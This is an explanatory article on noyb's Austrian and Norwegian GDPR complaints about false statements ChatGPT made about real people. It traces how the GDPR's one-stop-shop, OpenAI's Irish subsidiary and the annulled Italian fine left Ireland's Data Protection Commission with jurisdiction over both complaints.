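# noyb's ChatGPT complaints and the GDPR one-stop-shop: who has jurisdiction and what has come of them

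## How the GDPR chooses a regulator, and OpenAI's move to Ireland

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together with the EU countries form the European Economic Area (EEA). Each EEA country has its own supervisory authority, a public regulator that receives complaints under the GDPR and can order companies to change how they use people's data.

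Two people have complained to data protection authorities about false statements by ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. In April 2024, a public figure complained to Austria's Datenschutzbehörde (DSB) that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for them. In March 2025, a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained to Norway's Datatilsynet. ChatGPT had described him as a convict who had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third, and had included true details such as his home town. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) now has both complaints.

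The DPC has decided neither complaint, on the latest records available. The Austrian case was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a public log of the proceedings. The Norwegian case was pending according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in August 2026.

noyb is the organisation behind both complaints. It is a non-profit in Vienna with a staff of about twenty, and its managing director is Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who became known for his cases against transfers of European data to the United States. It picks cases that it hopes will set a precedent or force regulators to act, and in 2025 it had some 460 of them pending. Article 80(1) GDPR lets a person mandate a non-profit of this kind to lodge a complaint in their name, provided that it works in the public interest and is active in data protection. So the complainants are the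 two individuals, and noyb acts for them.

### The default rule and the one-stop-shop

People can complain to the authority of the country where they live or work, or where they think the breach happened (Article 77). That authority may not be the one that investigates and decides the complaint, and most of the dispute over the ChatGPT complaints arises because the two can differ.

By default, Article 55 gives each national authority jurisdiction in its own country. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people inside it. A foreign company with users across Europe but no base there can therefore face separate investigations and fines from every national authority at once.

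The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is in that position. When the DPC wrote to DeepSeek in early 2025, it asked only about the data of people in Ireland. Humphries reported for Reuters that DeepSeek had not designated Ireland as its EU headquarters. About a dozen European authorities have been investigating the company in parallel, according to *Establish, Then Escape*, a commentary by members of the AI-Regulation Chair, a French research group. OpenAI was in the same position through 2023. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe...*, reported that by that September the company had run into trouble with the authorities in Spain and in Italy, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT, and that someone had just lodged a complaint in Poland.

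Article 56(1) contains the exception, which lawyers call the one-stop-shop. If a company has its main or only establishment in an EEA country, that country's authority acts as lead authority for the company's cross-border processing.

The company in question is normally the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, though the rule also covers processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Processing is cross-border if the controller has establishments in more than one member state and processes the data in the course of their activities. It is also cross-border if the controller has a single establishment in the EU whose processing substantially affects people in more than one member state, or is likely to. A single Irish company that provides ChatGPT to the whole EEA fits the second description.

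Article 4(16) defines a controller's "main establishment" as the place of its central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU establishments decides the purposes and means of processing and has the power to have those decisions carried out, in which case that establishment is the main one. The definition does not cover the case where nobody in the EU takes those decisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit and which settles disputes between them, addressed this case in its Opinion 4/2024. In a set of conference slides, *L’Europa val bene una birra*, Zallone (2026) explained the consequence for the many companies with an Irish subsidiary. If the real decisions come from outside the EU, Zallone concluded, the company has no main establishment in the EU and the one-stop-shop does not apply.

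Besides the lead authority, other authorities are "concerned" in a case if the company has an establishment in their country, if the processing substantially affects people living there, or if they received the complaint. The DSB and Datatilsynet therefore remain concerned authorities after sending their files to Dublin. The lead authority is the company's sole point of contact and drafts the decision, but it must share the draft with the concerned authorities. If they object and the two sides cannot agree, the EDPB decides.

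Article 56(2) also allows an authority to handle a complaint itself if the matter relates only to an establishment in its own country, or substantially affects people only in its own country. It must first tell the lead authority, which then has three weeks to decide whether to take the case. It is not obvious how this applies to a chatbot. A complaint about a single false story about a Norwegian looks like a Norwegian matter, but a complaint about how OpenAI handles personal data looks like a European one, because the system works the same way in every country. noyb's complaint in Norway asks for both the removal of the story and changes to the model.

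Under two other, narrower exceptions, a concerned authority can take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people (Article 66), and it can act if the lead authority declines a case. The one-stop-shop binds only regulators, so someone who sues a company in court does not have to go through the cross-border procedure. noyb counts this as one of the advantages of a lawsuit, though a lawsuit usually costs more than a complaint.

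### OpenAI's Irish company

OpenAI set up its subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, on 24 March 2023. Rome's civil court recorded this date from OpenAI's pleadings in a case against the Garante, Italy's data protection authority (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). ChatGPT was then less than four months old, and an American company served its European users.

On 13 September 2023 OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, said the office would not be the company's European headquarters. Meyer counted nine vacancies there, among them an associate general counsel, an Irish policy lead, a privacy programme manager and a privacy software engineer.

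OpenAI took the step that mattered for jurisdiction at the end of December 2023, when it emailed users about new terms under which its Irish company would provide services such as ChatGPT to residents of the EEA and Switzerland from 15 February 2024. British users stayed with the American company. *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office* (Mc Gowran, 2024) reported that the privacy policy changed along with the terms, making OpenAI Ireland Limited the controller for EEA and Swiss residents. A later version, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2024), gives a Dublin address for the controller and calls the DPC "our lead supervisory authority".

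The GDPR has no procedure for appointing a lead authority. The role depends on where the company actually has its establishment, and the authority there must verify this for itself. A company cannot settle the matter by stating it in a policy. The DPC has staff for this work, and the Data Protection Commission's *Who we are* lists "Lead Supervisory Authority Evaluations" among the duties of one of its senior officials.

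The DPC accepted the role of lead authority in a communication to OpenAI. OpenAI told the Rome court that it received this communication on 15 February 2024, the day the new terms took effect, and that the DPC used it to formally recognise OpenAI Ireland as an establishment for the purposes of the GDPR. The Garante, OpenAI's opponent in that case, disagreed with it about nearly everything else but accepted that the DPC had been lead authority from that date. The DPC appears to have made no public announcement, but it takes the role for granted in later documents. In a May 2025 document about a Dutch complaint against OpenAI Ireland, the Data Protection Commission (2025) said that the Dutch authority had sent the case to Dublin on 2 April 2024 because the DPC was competent under Article 56(1).

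### Why February 2024 and not March 2023

The EDPB treats OpenAI as having had no establishment in the EU until 15 February 2024. Some accounts wrongly give this as the date the Irish company was formed. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, says OpenAI established the company that day, but it had been formed nearly eleven months earlier. The Rome court made a similar error in its reasoning, although it had recorded the 2023 date a few pages earlier.

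Registering a company in an EU country does not by itself create an establishment there under the GDPR. The regulation's recitals describe an establishment as the effective and real exercise of activity through stable arrangements, and add that the legal form is not decisive. For the one-stop-shop to apply, the processing must also take place in the context of the establishment's activities. Before 15 February 2024, OpenAI's American company provided ChatGPT to Europeans and was the controller of their data. The Irish company already existed but, at least on paper, had no part in the processing that national authorities were looking into. From that date the Irish company was both the provider and the controller, and it had the DPC's recognition.

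This is probably the best explanation of the Board's date, but the date is open to dispute. OpenAI's developer terms of 10 January 2024 already named the Irish company as the contracting party for developers in the EEA and Switzerland, as Bai (2024) noted in *OpenAI specifies further plugin exports rules*. A lawyer could argue that a company with contracts and an office in Dublin was an establishment of some sort before February. This doesn't affect noyb's two complaints, which both came after the change, but it matters a good deal for the investigations that other authorities had opened in 2023.

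### Two readings of the move

OpenAI presented Ireland as an ordinary business choice. When the company announced its Dublin office, its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the country's workforce and support for innovation. The company also liked Ireland's close links between business, universities, government and start-ups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens Dublin office to better understand the EU*. Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok also run their European data protection affairs from Ireland. A company with millions of European users would need a European subsidiary at some point, regardless of what its regulators were doing.

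The trade press mostly saw the move as a way to deal with fewer regulators. Business Post's *OpenAI shifts responsibility for data privacy oversight to Dublin* described it as a move to reduce regulatory risk, and ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* called it a concerted effort to reduce friction across the EU. Meyer had anticipated this in September 2023, when he wrote that OpenAI would do better to set up officially in one place, and that Ireland's authority was "generally quite friendly to Big Tech". Critics of the DPC have long complained that it is slow and lenient, though it has also fined several large companies. In January 2024 OpenAI's Dublin office had only five vacancies, which Techzine's *OpenAI’s new Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns* took as a sign that the office was little more than a legal address.

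Some of this coverage overstated the effect. *ChatGPT aims to consolidate regulatory risk in EU*, a brief from the IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association, said that other countries would no longer be able to run their own investigations and would have to refer their concerns to Ireland. That is roughly right for cross-border cases, but the brief omits the exceptions for local and urgent cases and the say that concerned authorities have in the final decision.

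The two readings are compatible, and the dates partly support both. OpenAI registered the Irish company six days before the Italian ban, so the subsidiary cannot have been a response to it. The transfer of European users to that subsidiary could have been a response to regulators, because it followed most of a year of trouble with national authorities. By then, the benefit of having a single regulator was clear to anyone who followed the subject. No public evidence from inside OpenAI establishes its motive.

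A company may legally choose its EU base for any reason, including the regulator that comes with it, provided that the base is real in the sense that Article 4(16) requires. The more serious objection is therefore about where OpenAI makes its decisions. Lukasz Olejnik, the privacy researcher behind the Polish complaint, told ITPro that the American headquarters made the substantial decisions about the product's design, and that a local desk in Dublin would not necessarily change how European authorities saw the matter. The Garante took the opposite view. Its December press release, *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024), described Ireland as the seat of OpenAI's European headquarters, although Kwon had said Dublin would not be that. In a complaint filed in Austria about ten weeks after the change of provider, noyb argued that the Irish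 office does not count.

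## The ChatGPT taskforce and the cases opened before Ireland took over

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had no lead authority in Europe until February 2024. Italy's Garante was the first authority to act in that period, and it went furthest. Its case later tested what happens to a national investigation when the company gains an Irish establishment partway through.

### The Italian ban and the taskforce

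On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. Press reports about the bug prompted the Garante to open an investigation, according to its decision fining OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

The investigation soon extended beyond the bug. On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on them. It also objected that some of ChatGPT's statements about people were untrue and that nothing stopped children from signing up.

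On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, one of which bears directly on noyb's complaints. OpenAI had to offer people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, an online tool for correcting false data about themselves in ChatGPT's answers. If correcting the data was technically impossible, OpenAI had to let them have it erased.

OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met this condition, although it was still researching how to correct errors. In the meantime, people could send an email or fill in the form for objections and deletions. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Where that failed, it said, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

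Other authorities soon opened cases too. Besides the Spanish and Polish cases, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, lists investigations in France and several German states. The French authority had received at least five complaints.

The EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante published its conditions. Without a lead authority, the national regulators could reach contradictory conclusions about the same service. The arrangement was also hard on OpenAI, which told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had to answer many authorities in a very short time.

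The taskforce was a forum for coordination and had no power to decide cases. The EDPB set out the taskforce's mandate on 16 January 2024, and its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) reproduces it. The authorities were to exchange information about their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, coordinate their public statements, and quickly identify issues that needed a common approach. The EDPB also asked for a public report on the interim results.

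The members drew up a shared questionnaire that each authority could choose to use in its exchanges with OpenAI. The EDPB later published it as an annex to the report. The law firm Philip Lee described it as five pages of very detailed questions and recommended it to other companies as a guide to what regulators might ask them.

### The report of May 2024

The taskforce's report is dated 23 May 2024. By then OpenAI's Irish company had been the provider for three months, and the national investigations were still open. According to the EDPB's announcement (2024), the report contains "preliminary views" and does not prejudge the outcome of any authority's investigation. The taskforce described these views as a common denominator, meaning the points on which the authorities could agree.

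It therefore binds nobody, including the DPC, but it is still the closest Europe's regulators have come to a joint position on false statements by a chatbot. According to William Fry, the taskforce included every EU supervisory authority, so the DPC presumably agreed to the text.

The taskforce treated the one-stop-shop as applying to OpenAI's cross-border processing from 15 February 2024. The authorities would continue to coordinate their investigations into earlier processing. However, a footnote added that they should transfer pending proceedings to the lead authority if an infringement was of a "continuing or continuous nature", a qualification that became important in Italy.

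To assess whether OpenAI's processing was lawful, the taskforce divided it into five stages:

- collecting the training data, including by scraping websites;
- filtering and preparing the data;
- training the model;
- handling users' prompts and generating answers;
- using the prompts for further training.

OpenAI relied on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training. This allows a company to process personal data without consent if it needs to do so for a legitimate purpose and people's interests do not outweigh that purpose. The taskforce did not decide whether OpenAI met this test, but said that safeguards could help its case, such as excluding certain sources and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. OpenAI would have to prove that these safeguards worked. The taskforce also warned that finding sensitive data online, such as health information, does not necessarily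 mean that the person chose to make it public.

On fairness, the taskforce said that a company that opens a chatbot to the public has to expect people to type in personal data, and cannot escape its duties by making users responsible in its terms for what they enter. On transparency, it accepted that a company may be unable to notify everyone whose data it scrapes, but said that users must know if their prompts may be used as training data.

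The passage on accuracy matters most for noyb's complaints. In the Italian case, OpenAI had defended itself largely by pointing to its warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, which had appeared in a pop-up since the launch and also on its help pages. OpenAI also cited studies in which its models produced made-up information less often than its main competitors' models.

The taskforce wanted providers to warn users that the text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The transparency principle requires this warning, but accuracy is a separate duty, and the taskforce concluded that the warnings were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

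The taskforce said that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to ChatGPT, even though it accepted that OpenAI trains the model to produce text and not necessarily to supply correct facts, and that a system built on probabilities will sometimes invent things. Article 5(1)(d) requires a company to correct or erase data that are inaccurate in view of the purpose for which it processes them, so OpenAI could argue that a false sentence is accurate enough for its purpose. The taskforce did not accept this conclusion and said that users are likely to take what ChatGPT tells them about a person as fact. It added that companies cannot use technical impossibility to excuse a failure to comply with the GDPR.

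This seems right, at least about warnings. A pop-up may make the reader more careful, but it doesn't correct or erase the false statement. It also does little for someone like Holmen, whose neighbours might believe the story anyway.

The press overstated this passage. The headlines of Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) and Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) read like rulings, but the taskforce's sentence covers only measures taken for transparency. The taskforce did not rule on OpenAI's other measures, such as blocking a person's name, or say what would be enough.

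The taskforce said just as little about the right to correction. It wrote that people must be able to exercise their rights easily, and noted that OpenAI steers them towards erasure when correction is not feasible "due to the technical complexity of ChatGPT". GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* took this to mean that people cannot get false information about themselves corrected but can stop ChatGPT from repeating it. The taskforce did not say whether this is lawful. OpenAI can point out that the Garante's April 2023 conditions allowed erasure as a fallback. noyb disputes the practice in its Austrian complaint.

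After the report, in February 2025, the EDPB extended the taskforce's work from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general, so that the authorities could respond together to urgent cases. A later update to *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT* (Werner, 2024) dates the extension to late 2024, which is slightly too early.

### The Italian fine

The Garante served formal charges on OpenAI on 26 January 2024 without waiting for the taskforce. This was ten days after the EDPB had settled the mandate and about three weeks before the change of provider. One of the charges was a breach of the accuracy principle. OpenAI ended its defence on that charge with an argument about jurisdiction. It said its Irish company had been responsible for the service since 15 February, so it would discuss any accuracy problems with the DPC.

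On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the data breach of March 2023;
- identified no legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT;
- given people inadequate information about the use of their data;
- had no system for checking users' ages;
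- failed to carry out an earlier information campaign as the Garante had ordered.

Accuracy is missing from this list, which comes from the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, probably because of how the Garante divided the case. The Garante kept the infringements it considered finished before 15 February 2024 and sent the DPC its files on those it considered ongoing. The failure to report the data breach, for example, was complete when the 72-hour deadline passed on 23 March 2023. The Garante considered the question of whether legitimate interest could justify the training at all to be ongoing, so it left that to the DPC. ChatGPT was still making false statements about people after February 2024, so the accuracy charge most likely went to the DPC as well. If so, the DPC has had an Italian file on the central issue in noyb's complaints since around the end of 2024.

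The data breach also gives some indication of why OpenAI chose Ireland. The company reported the breach within 72 hours, but to the DPC, on 23 March 2023. That was a day before it registered its Irish subsidiary and a week before the Italian ban. OpenAI told the Garante that it was already setting up the subsidiary as its only EU establishment, and that it had assumed the DPC would inform the other authorities. The Garante rejected this explanation because the Irish company did not yet exist. OpenAI was evidently treating the DPC as its regulator before its trouble with the other authorities began.

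### The annulment

OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's civil court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision entirely. The full reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

OpenAI had raised ten grounds. The judge accepted the first, that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and did not consider the others. The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the €15 million fine was too high.

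The GDPR has no rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment during a case, so the judge relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which the French and Swedish authorities had requested. In the EDPB's view, the lead role can pass to another authority until a final decision is made. If a company from outside the EEA sets up its main or only establishment in an EEA country during a case, it benefits from the one-stop-shop, and "every pending proceeding" moves to that country's authority. Work already done remains valid, and the new lead authority can use the evidence.

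The judge treated the opinion as an authoritative guide, although it is not legislation. On this reading, the Garante was entitled to open its sanctions procedure in January 2024 but should have handed the case to the DPC once the Irish establishment was recognised on 15 February, and by November it no longer had the power to decide.

The Garante based its defence on a sentence in which the EDPB described the scope of its opinion. The Board wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is a single act or omission that lasts over time, and a continuous one is a series of similar acts. The Garante concluded that the transfer rule covered only these two kinds, and that an authority kept its power over infringements that had ended before the company moved.

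The judge disagreed, reasoning that "mainly" does not mean "only" and that the EDPB had only described the cases in which the problem comes up most often. The judge also objected to the Garante's approach on practical grounds. The date of a final decision is easy to establish, but lawyers can argue at length over whether an infringement has ended. Under that approach, a court would have to examine the substance of a case before it knew which authority had jurisdiction, and one investigation could be split between several authorities, as had happened here.

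Both sides had invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. The Garante used the date of the infringements, and OpenAI used the date of the decision. The judge found the principle irrelevant because only the facts had changed, not the law.

As further support, the judge noted that other authorities had opened proceedings against OpenAI over the same conduct, then declined jurisdiction and sent their files to Dublin. The judgment cites three documents from OpenAI's evidence for this but does not name the authorities, so it is unclear which of the 2023 investigations the DPC now has. None of them had led to a published final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026, according to an essay by Christakis for the Cross-Border Data Forum. He recalls that, shortly after the Italian fine, an official at another authority told him its decision on OpenAI was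 ready and about to be published. He suspects that the move to Ireland absorbed or froze several of the cases.

### Who can act on the launch period

Christakis and Giulio Monga criticised the ruling in a June 2026 European Law Blog article, *Establish, Then Escape*. They argue that the judge erased the distinction between finished and continuing infringements without examining it, even though that distinction should determine which authority can act.

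That is a little harsh, since the judge gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction. But the judge's reading of the opinion is open to doubt. In the sentence containing "mainly", the EDPB explains that, for a change of establishment to come into play, the infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time". The judge took this as a remark about frequency, but it could equally refer to infringements that were still going on when the company moved. The footnote in the taskforce's report supports this second reading, because the authorities mention transfers there only for cases about continuing or continuous infringements. The judgment does not mention the footnote. However, the part of the opinion that sets out the rule supports the court, because it covers every pending proceeding and makes no exception for finished infringements.

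Christakis and Monga's more serious worry is that no authority in Europe can now act on the infringements of ChatGPT's launch period. A lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. The Garante may therefore have lost its power in February 2024 without the DPC ever acquiring any over what happened before then.

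The text of the GDPR gives them some support. The one-stop-shop covers cross-border processing, which by definition requires at least one establishment in the EU. The EDPB applied this logic in its opinion to the opposite case, where a company loses its establishment in the EEA. The company's processing is then no longer cross-border, and each national authority regains full jurisdiction. By the same logic, OpenAI's processing in early 2023 was not cross-border in the legal sense. The Garante weakened its own position by calling the processing cross-border in its decision, on the ground that it affected people in several countries.

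Under the EDPB's opinion, the DPC takes over the case and the original authority takes part. The EDPB said an advantage of this rule is a lower risk that no authority considers itself in charge. However, an EDPB opinion cannot give the DPC a power it lacks under the GDPR, and the judge did not explain where the DPC's power over the earlier conduct would come from.

Christakis and Monga illustrate the stakes with DeepSeek. If the company set up an EU establishment and obtained recognition for it a month before one of the dozen authorities investigating it issued a fine, that fine and all the pending cases would fall. To prevent abuse, the opinion requires the establishment to be real and have a lasting purpose. This would rule out a sham office, but not a genuine one opened at a convenient moment.

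The court's rule is easier to apply, but the critics have the better argument about the GDPR itself. Christakis and Monga consider the question unsettled and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to answer it. The DPC does not appear to have published a decision on OpenAI's conduct before February 2024. Such a decision would at least show whether the DPC believes it has the power to rule on that conduct.

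The Garante could also have appealed the ruling in Italy. When it received the ruling in March 2026, it said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the reasons. No appeal appears to have been reported since.

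## How the Austrian and Norwegian complaints reached Dublin

noyb filed both of its complaints after OpenAI's Irish company had taken over ChatGPT in Europe, but in each it named the American company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, as the respondent. It wanted the authorities in Vienna and Oslo to keep the cases and decide them. Both cases went to Ireland anyway.

### A wrong date of birth

The complainant in the Austrian case is Schrems, noyb's managing director. noyb described him only as a public figure, but he confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him. On 4 December 2023 he asked OpenAI to provide the personal data it held about him and to erase the false date.

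OpenAI replied on 7 February 2024 that it could not correct the date. It could filter answers to prompts containing his name, but the filter would block everything ChatGPT produced about him, not only the date. According to noyb's statement announcing the complaint, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI also failed to disclose what data it processed about him, where the data came from or who had received them.

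In that statement noyb invoked the accuracy principle, the right to have false data corrected (Article 16) and the right of access to one's own data (Article 15). It asked the DSB to investigate how OpenAI processes personal data and what it does to keep that data accurate in its language models. It also asked the DSB to order OpenAI to answer the access request, bring its processing into line with the GDPR and pay a fine.

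A wrong birthday does little harm, but it makes a good test case because there is only one right answer, so nobody can defend ChatGPT's version as an opinion or a loose summary. Because Schrems is a public figure, the filter also looks like a poor remedy, since it would suppress a lot of true information to remove one error.

OpenAI replied eight days before its Irish company replaced the American one as controller. noyb could have argued that the refusal therefore predated any Irish role, but that probably wouldn't have kept the case in Vienna. When noyb filed, it considered the access request unanswered and the error uncorrected, so it was alleging continuing breaches. Even the Garante, which read the EDPB's transfer rule narrowly, accepted that continuing breaches go to the new lead authority.

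### An invented murder conviction

The Norwegian complaint concerns a much more serious falsehood about a man with no public role. In August 2024, Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. ChatGPT answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said he had killed them, tried to kill a third son and received a 21-year sentence.

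Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. OpenAI sent him a standard reply when he complained, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with Datatilsynet on 20 March 2025.

noyb told the BBC that Holmen had run several searches that day, including one for his brother, and that ChatGPT had produced a different false story each time. It acknowledged that these searches could have influenced the answer about his children. If so, it may be hard to establish how much of the story came from the model and how much from the conversation. noyb's response was that nobody outside OpenAI can find out, because the company does not answer access requests. The accuracy principle would cover the answer in either case, but the origin of the story affects what there is to erase.

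OpenAI told Euronews that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with online search (Davies, *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*, 2025). noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer repeats the false story about Holmen. But it objected in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the false data may still be inside the model, and that Holmen cannot be sure they are gone unless OpenAI retrains it. The original conversation also still existed at a permanent link when noyb filed the complaint.

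The complaint alleges only one breach, of the accuracy principle. Although noyb's public statement also criticises OpenAI over the right of access, the complaint makes no claim under Article 15. It asks Datatilsynet for three measures:

- an order to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen;
- a temporary restriction on the processing of his data during the investigation;
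- a fine, which noyb puts forward as a suggestion.

The complaint carries the case number C096, but its web address uses C097. Both numbers refer to the same case.

### Why noyb says Ireland is not in charge

noyb asked the DSB not to apply the one-stop-shop, and in the Norwegian complaint it set out at length why Datatilsynet should not apply it either. The argument starts with the language model. noyb's understanding is that an American company runs the model and that an American non-profit ultimately controls OpenAI's commercial companies. It infers that most or all decisions about why and how to process personal data are made in the United States.

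It then argues that the Dublin office has no real decision-making power. The address was in a shared building, the Liffey Trust Centre, which offers new businesses reduced rent and a year of management consultancy. A LinkedIn search in 2025 found only 22 employees, most of them in sales or customer support, plus a few in operations and the head of the office. noyb calls it "probably just a pro forma office", opened after the Italian ban so that OpenAI could shelter behind an inactive Irish regulator.

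noyb also has a fallback in case the Irish company does take some of the decisions. It would then be at most a joint controller, meaning one of several bodies that make these decisions together. Article 26(3) lets people exercise their GDPR rights against any one of the joint controllers. Holmen chose the American company, and noyb concludes that the Irish company's role makes no difference to Datatilsynet's jurisdiction.

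Finally, noyb cites an Italian inquiry into Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The Garante opened it on 8 March 2024, three weeks after the change of provider, without using the one-stop-shop.

### The test for a main establishment

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) is the best authority for noyb's position, though noyb did not cite it in the Norwegian complaint. In it, the Board answers a question from the French authority about companies whose European headquarters may not make the relevant decisions. The Board adopted the opinion on 13 February 2024, two days before OpenAI's new terms took effect.

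The French authority asked whether a central administration in the EU was enough for the one-stop-shop to apply, or whether regulators also needed evidence that the office makes the decisions about the processing and can have them carried out. The Board said regulators needed that evidence. Without it, the one-stop-shop should not apply to that processing, and every national authority can act on its own.

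The Board relied partly on the drafting history. The European Commission's original proposal would have given a company a main establishment even if nobody in the EU decided anything about the processing. The legislators deleted that part without replacing it, and the Board inferred that they wanted to reserve the one-stop-shop for companies that make these decisions in the EU.

The other main reason was practical, since a lead authority needs to be close to the people who can answer its questions and carry out its orders. In noyb's complaint, for example, Holmen wants OpenAI to fine-tune its model, and an order to do that would be of little use if it went to a sales office that had to pass it on to San Francisco.

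The opinion also puts the burden of proof on the company. OpenAI may point to its privacy policy and its internal records of processing, but the authorities can dispute its account and ask for more information. So noyb only had to give the authorities a good reason to ask, not prove that the Dublin office made no decisions. Two such reasons are that the office's staff are mostly salespeople and that Kwon said it would not be OpenAI's European headquarters.

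The evidence is limited because a LinkedIn search misses anyone without a profile, and a job title does not show who approves decisions about data. OpenAI had also advertised legal and privacy jobs in Dublin in 2023. What the staff are allowed to decide matters more than how many there are, and no public document establishes what decisions they can make.

The answer may also differ between kinds of processing, because the Board's test applies to each separately. The Irish company could decide how to handle deletion requests and filter answers in Europe while engineers in California decide how to train the model. noyb treats the whole language model as one operation, but under the Board's test Ireland might be in charge of Schrems's access request and not of the training that produced the wrong date.

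### Where the argument runs into trouble

The most serious difficulty is that the opinion may not apply to OpenAI. Article 4(16) defines the main establishment of a controller with establishments in more than one member state. But Article 56(1) also gives the lead role to the authority of a company's single establishment, and the Board expressly excluded that situation from its opinion. OpenAI had told the Garante that the Irish company would be its only establishment in the EU.

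If a company has a single establishment in the EU, the GDPR requires only that the cross-border processing take place in the context of that establishment's activities. A sales office could meet that test, because the GDPR does not say the office must make the decisions about the processing. Article 4(16) would apply only once OpenAI had an establishment in a second EU country.

noyb has a good answer to this. The Board's practical reason applies just as much to a company with one powerless office as to a company with several. It would be strange if OpenAI had a lead authority thanks to a sales office in Dublin and then lost it by opening another sales office in Paris. But the wording of Article 56(1) favours Ireland, and noyb would need a court or the Board to extend the reasoning of the opinion to a case that the Board set aside.

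noyb's use of *Google Spain*, a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, makes its position harder. The Court held that Google's search engine came under EU data protection law because its Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that made the search engine profitable. noyb argues that OpenAI's Irish sales staff likewise bring in money for the American company's processing, and uses this to support its claim that the Irish company is at most a joint controller.

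The judgment, however, was about when processing takes place in the context of a local establishment's activities, not about joint control. That is also the condition for giving a single establishment a lead authority. If Irish sales and American processing are as closely linked as noyb says, then OpenAI's processing has a European establishment in Dublin. This is so even though the establishment is a separate company, because its legal form is not decisive.

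noyb's fallback argument about joint controllers is stronger than it first appears, but it faces the same problem as before: noyb still has to show that the American company has no establishment in Ireland. The test in Article 4(16) concerns the establishments of a particular controller, so an Irish joint controller does not automatically give the American company a main establishment. But Article 26(3) covers whom people can exercise their rights against, not which authority decides their complaints. If a complainant could avoid the lead authority simply by naming the foreign parent company, the one-stop-shop would have little effect for any group that takes its decisions jointly with a parent outside the EU.

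The Sora example was already out of date when noyb used it, because the Garante had sent files on OpenAI to Dublin by the time noyb filed in Norway. In March 2024, OpenAI had announced Sora but not yet released it to the public, and the Board's opinion says that any authority may request information while it is still unclear whether processing is cross-border.

The complaint's account of OpenAI's motive has a similar flaw. It dates the Irish office from the September 2023 announcement and leaves out that OpenAI had registered the company before the Italian ban. The complaint is also unclear about who runs the model, because it first names OpenAI Global, LLC and later attributes the processing to OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

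None of this proves that OpenAI's Irish company makes the decisions that the GDPR requires of a main establishment, and noyb may well be right that it doesn't. But noyb is less likely to be right that Ireland therefore has no jurisdiction, at least while OpenAI had no other establishment in the EU.

### The referral from Austria

noyb's public log is the only detailed record of how the Austrian complaint moved. It consists of short notes by one of the parties, so it gives the dates but hardly any of the DSB's reasoning.

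| Date | Days after filing | Step recorded by noyb |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | 0 | noyb files the complaint |
| 2 May 2024 | 3 | The DSB asks noyb to add to its submissions |
| 23 May 2024 | 24 | The DSB attempts conciliation and warns that it will otherwise send the case to Ireland |
| 29 May 2024 | 30 | The DSB says it is processing noyb's latest communication |
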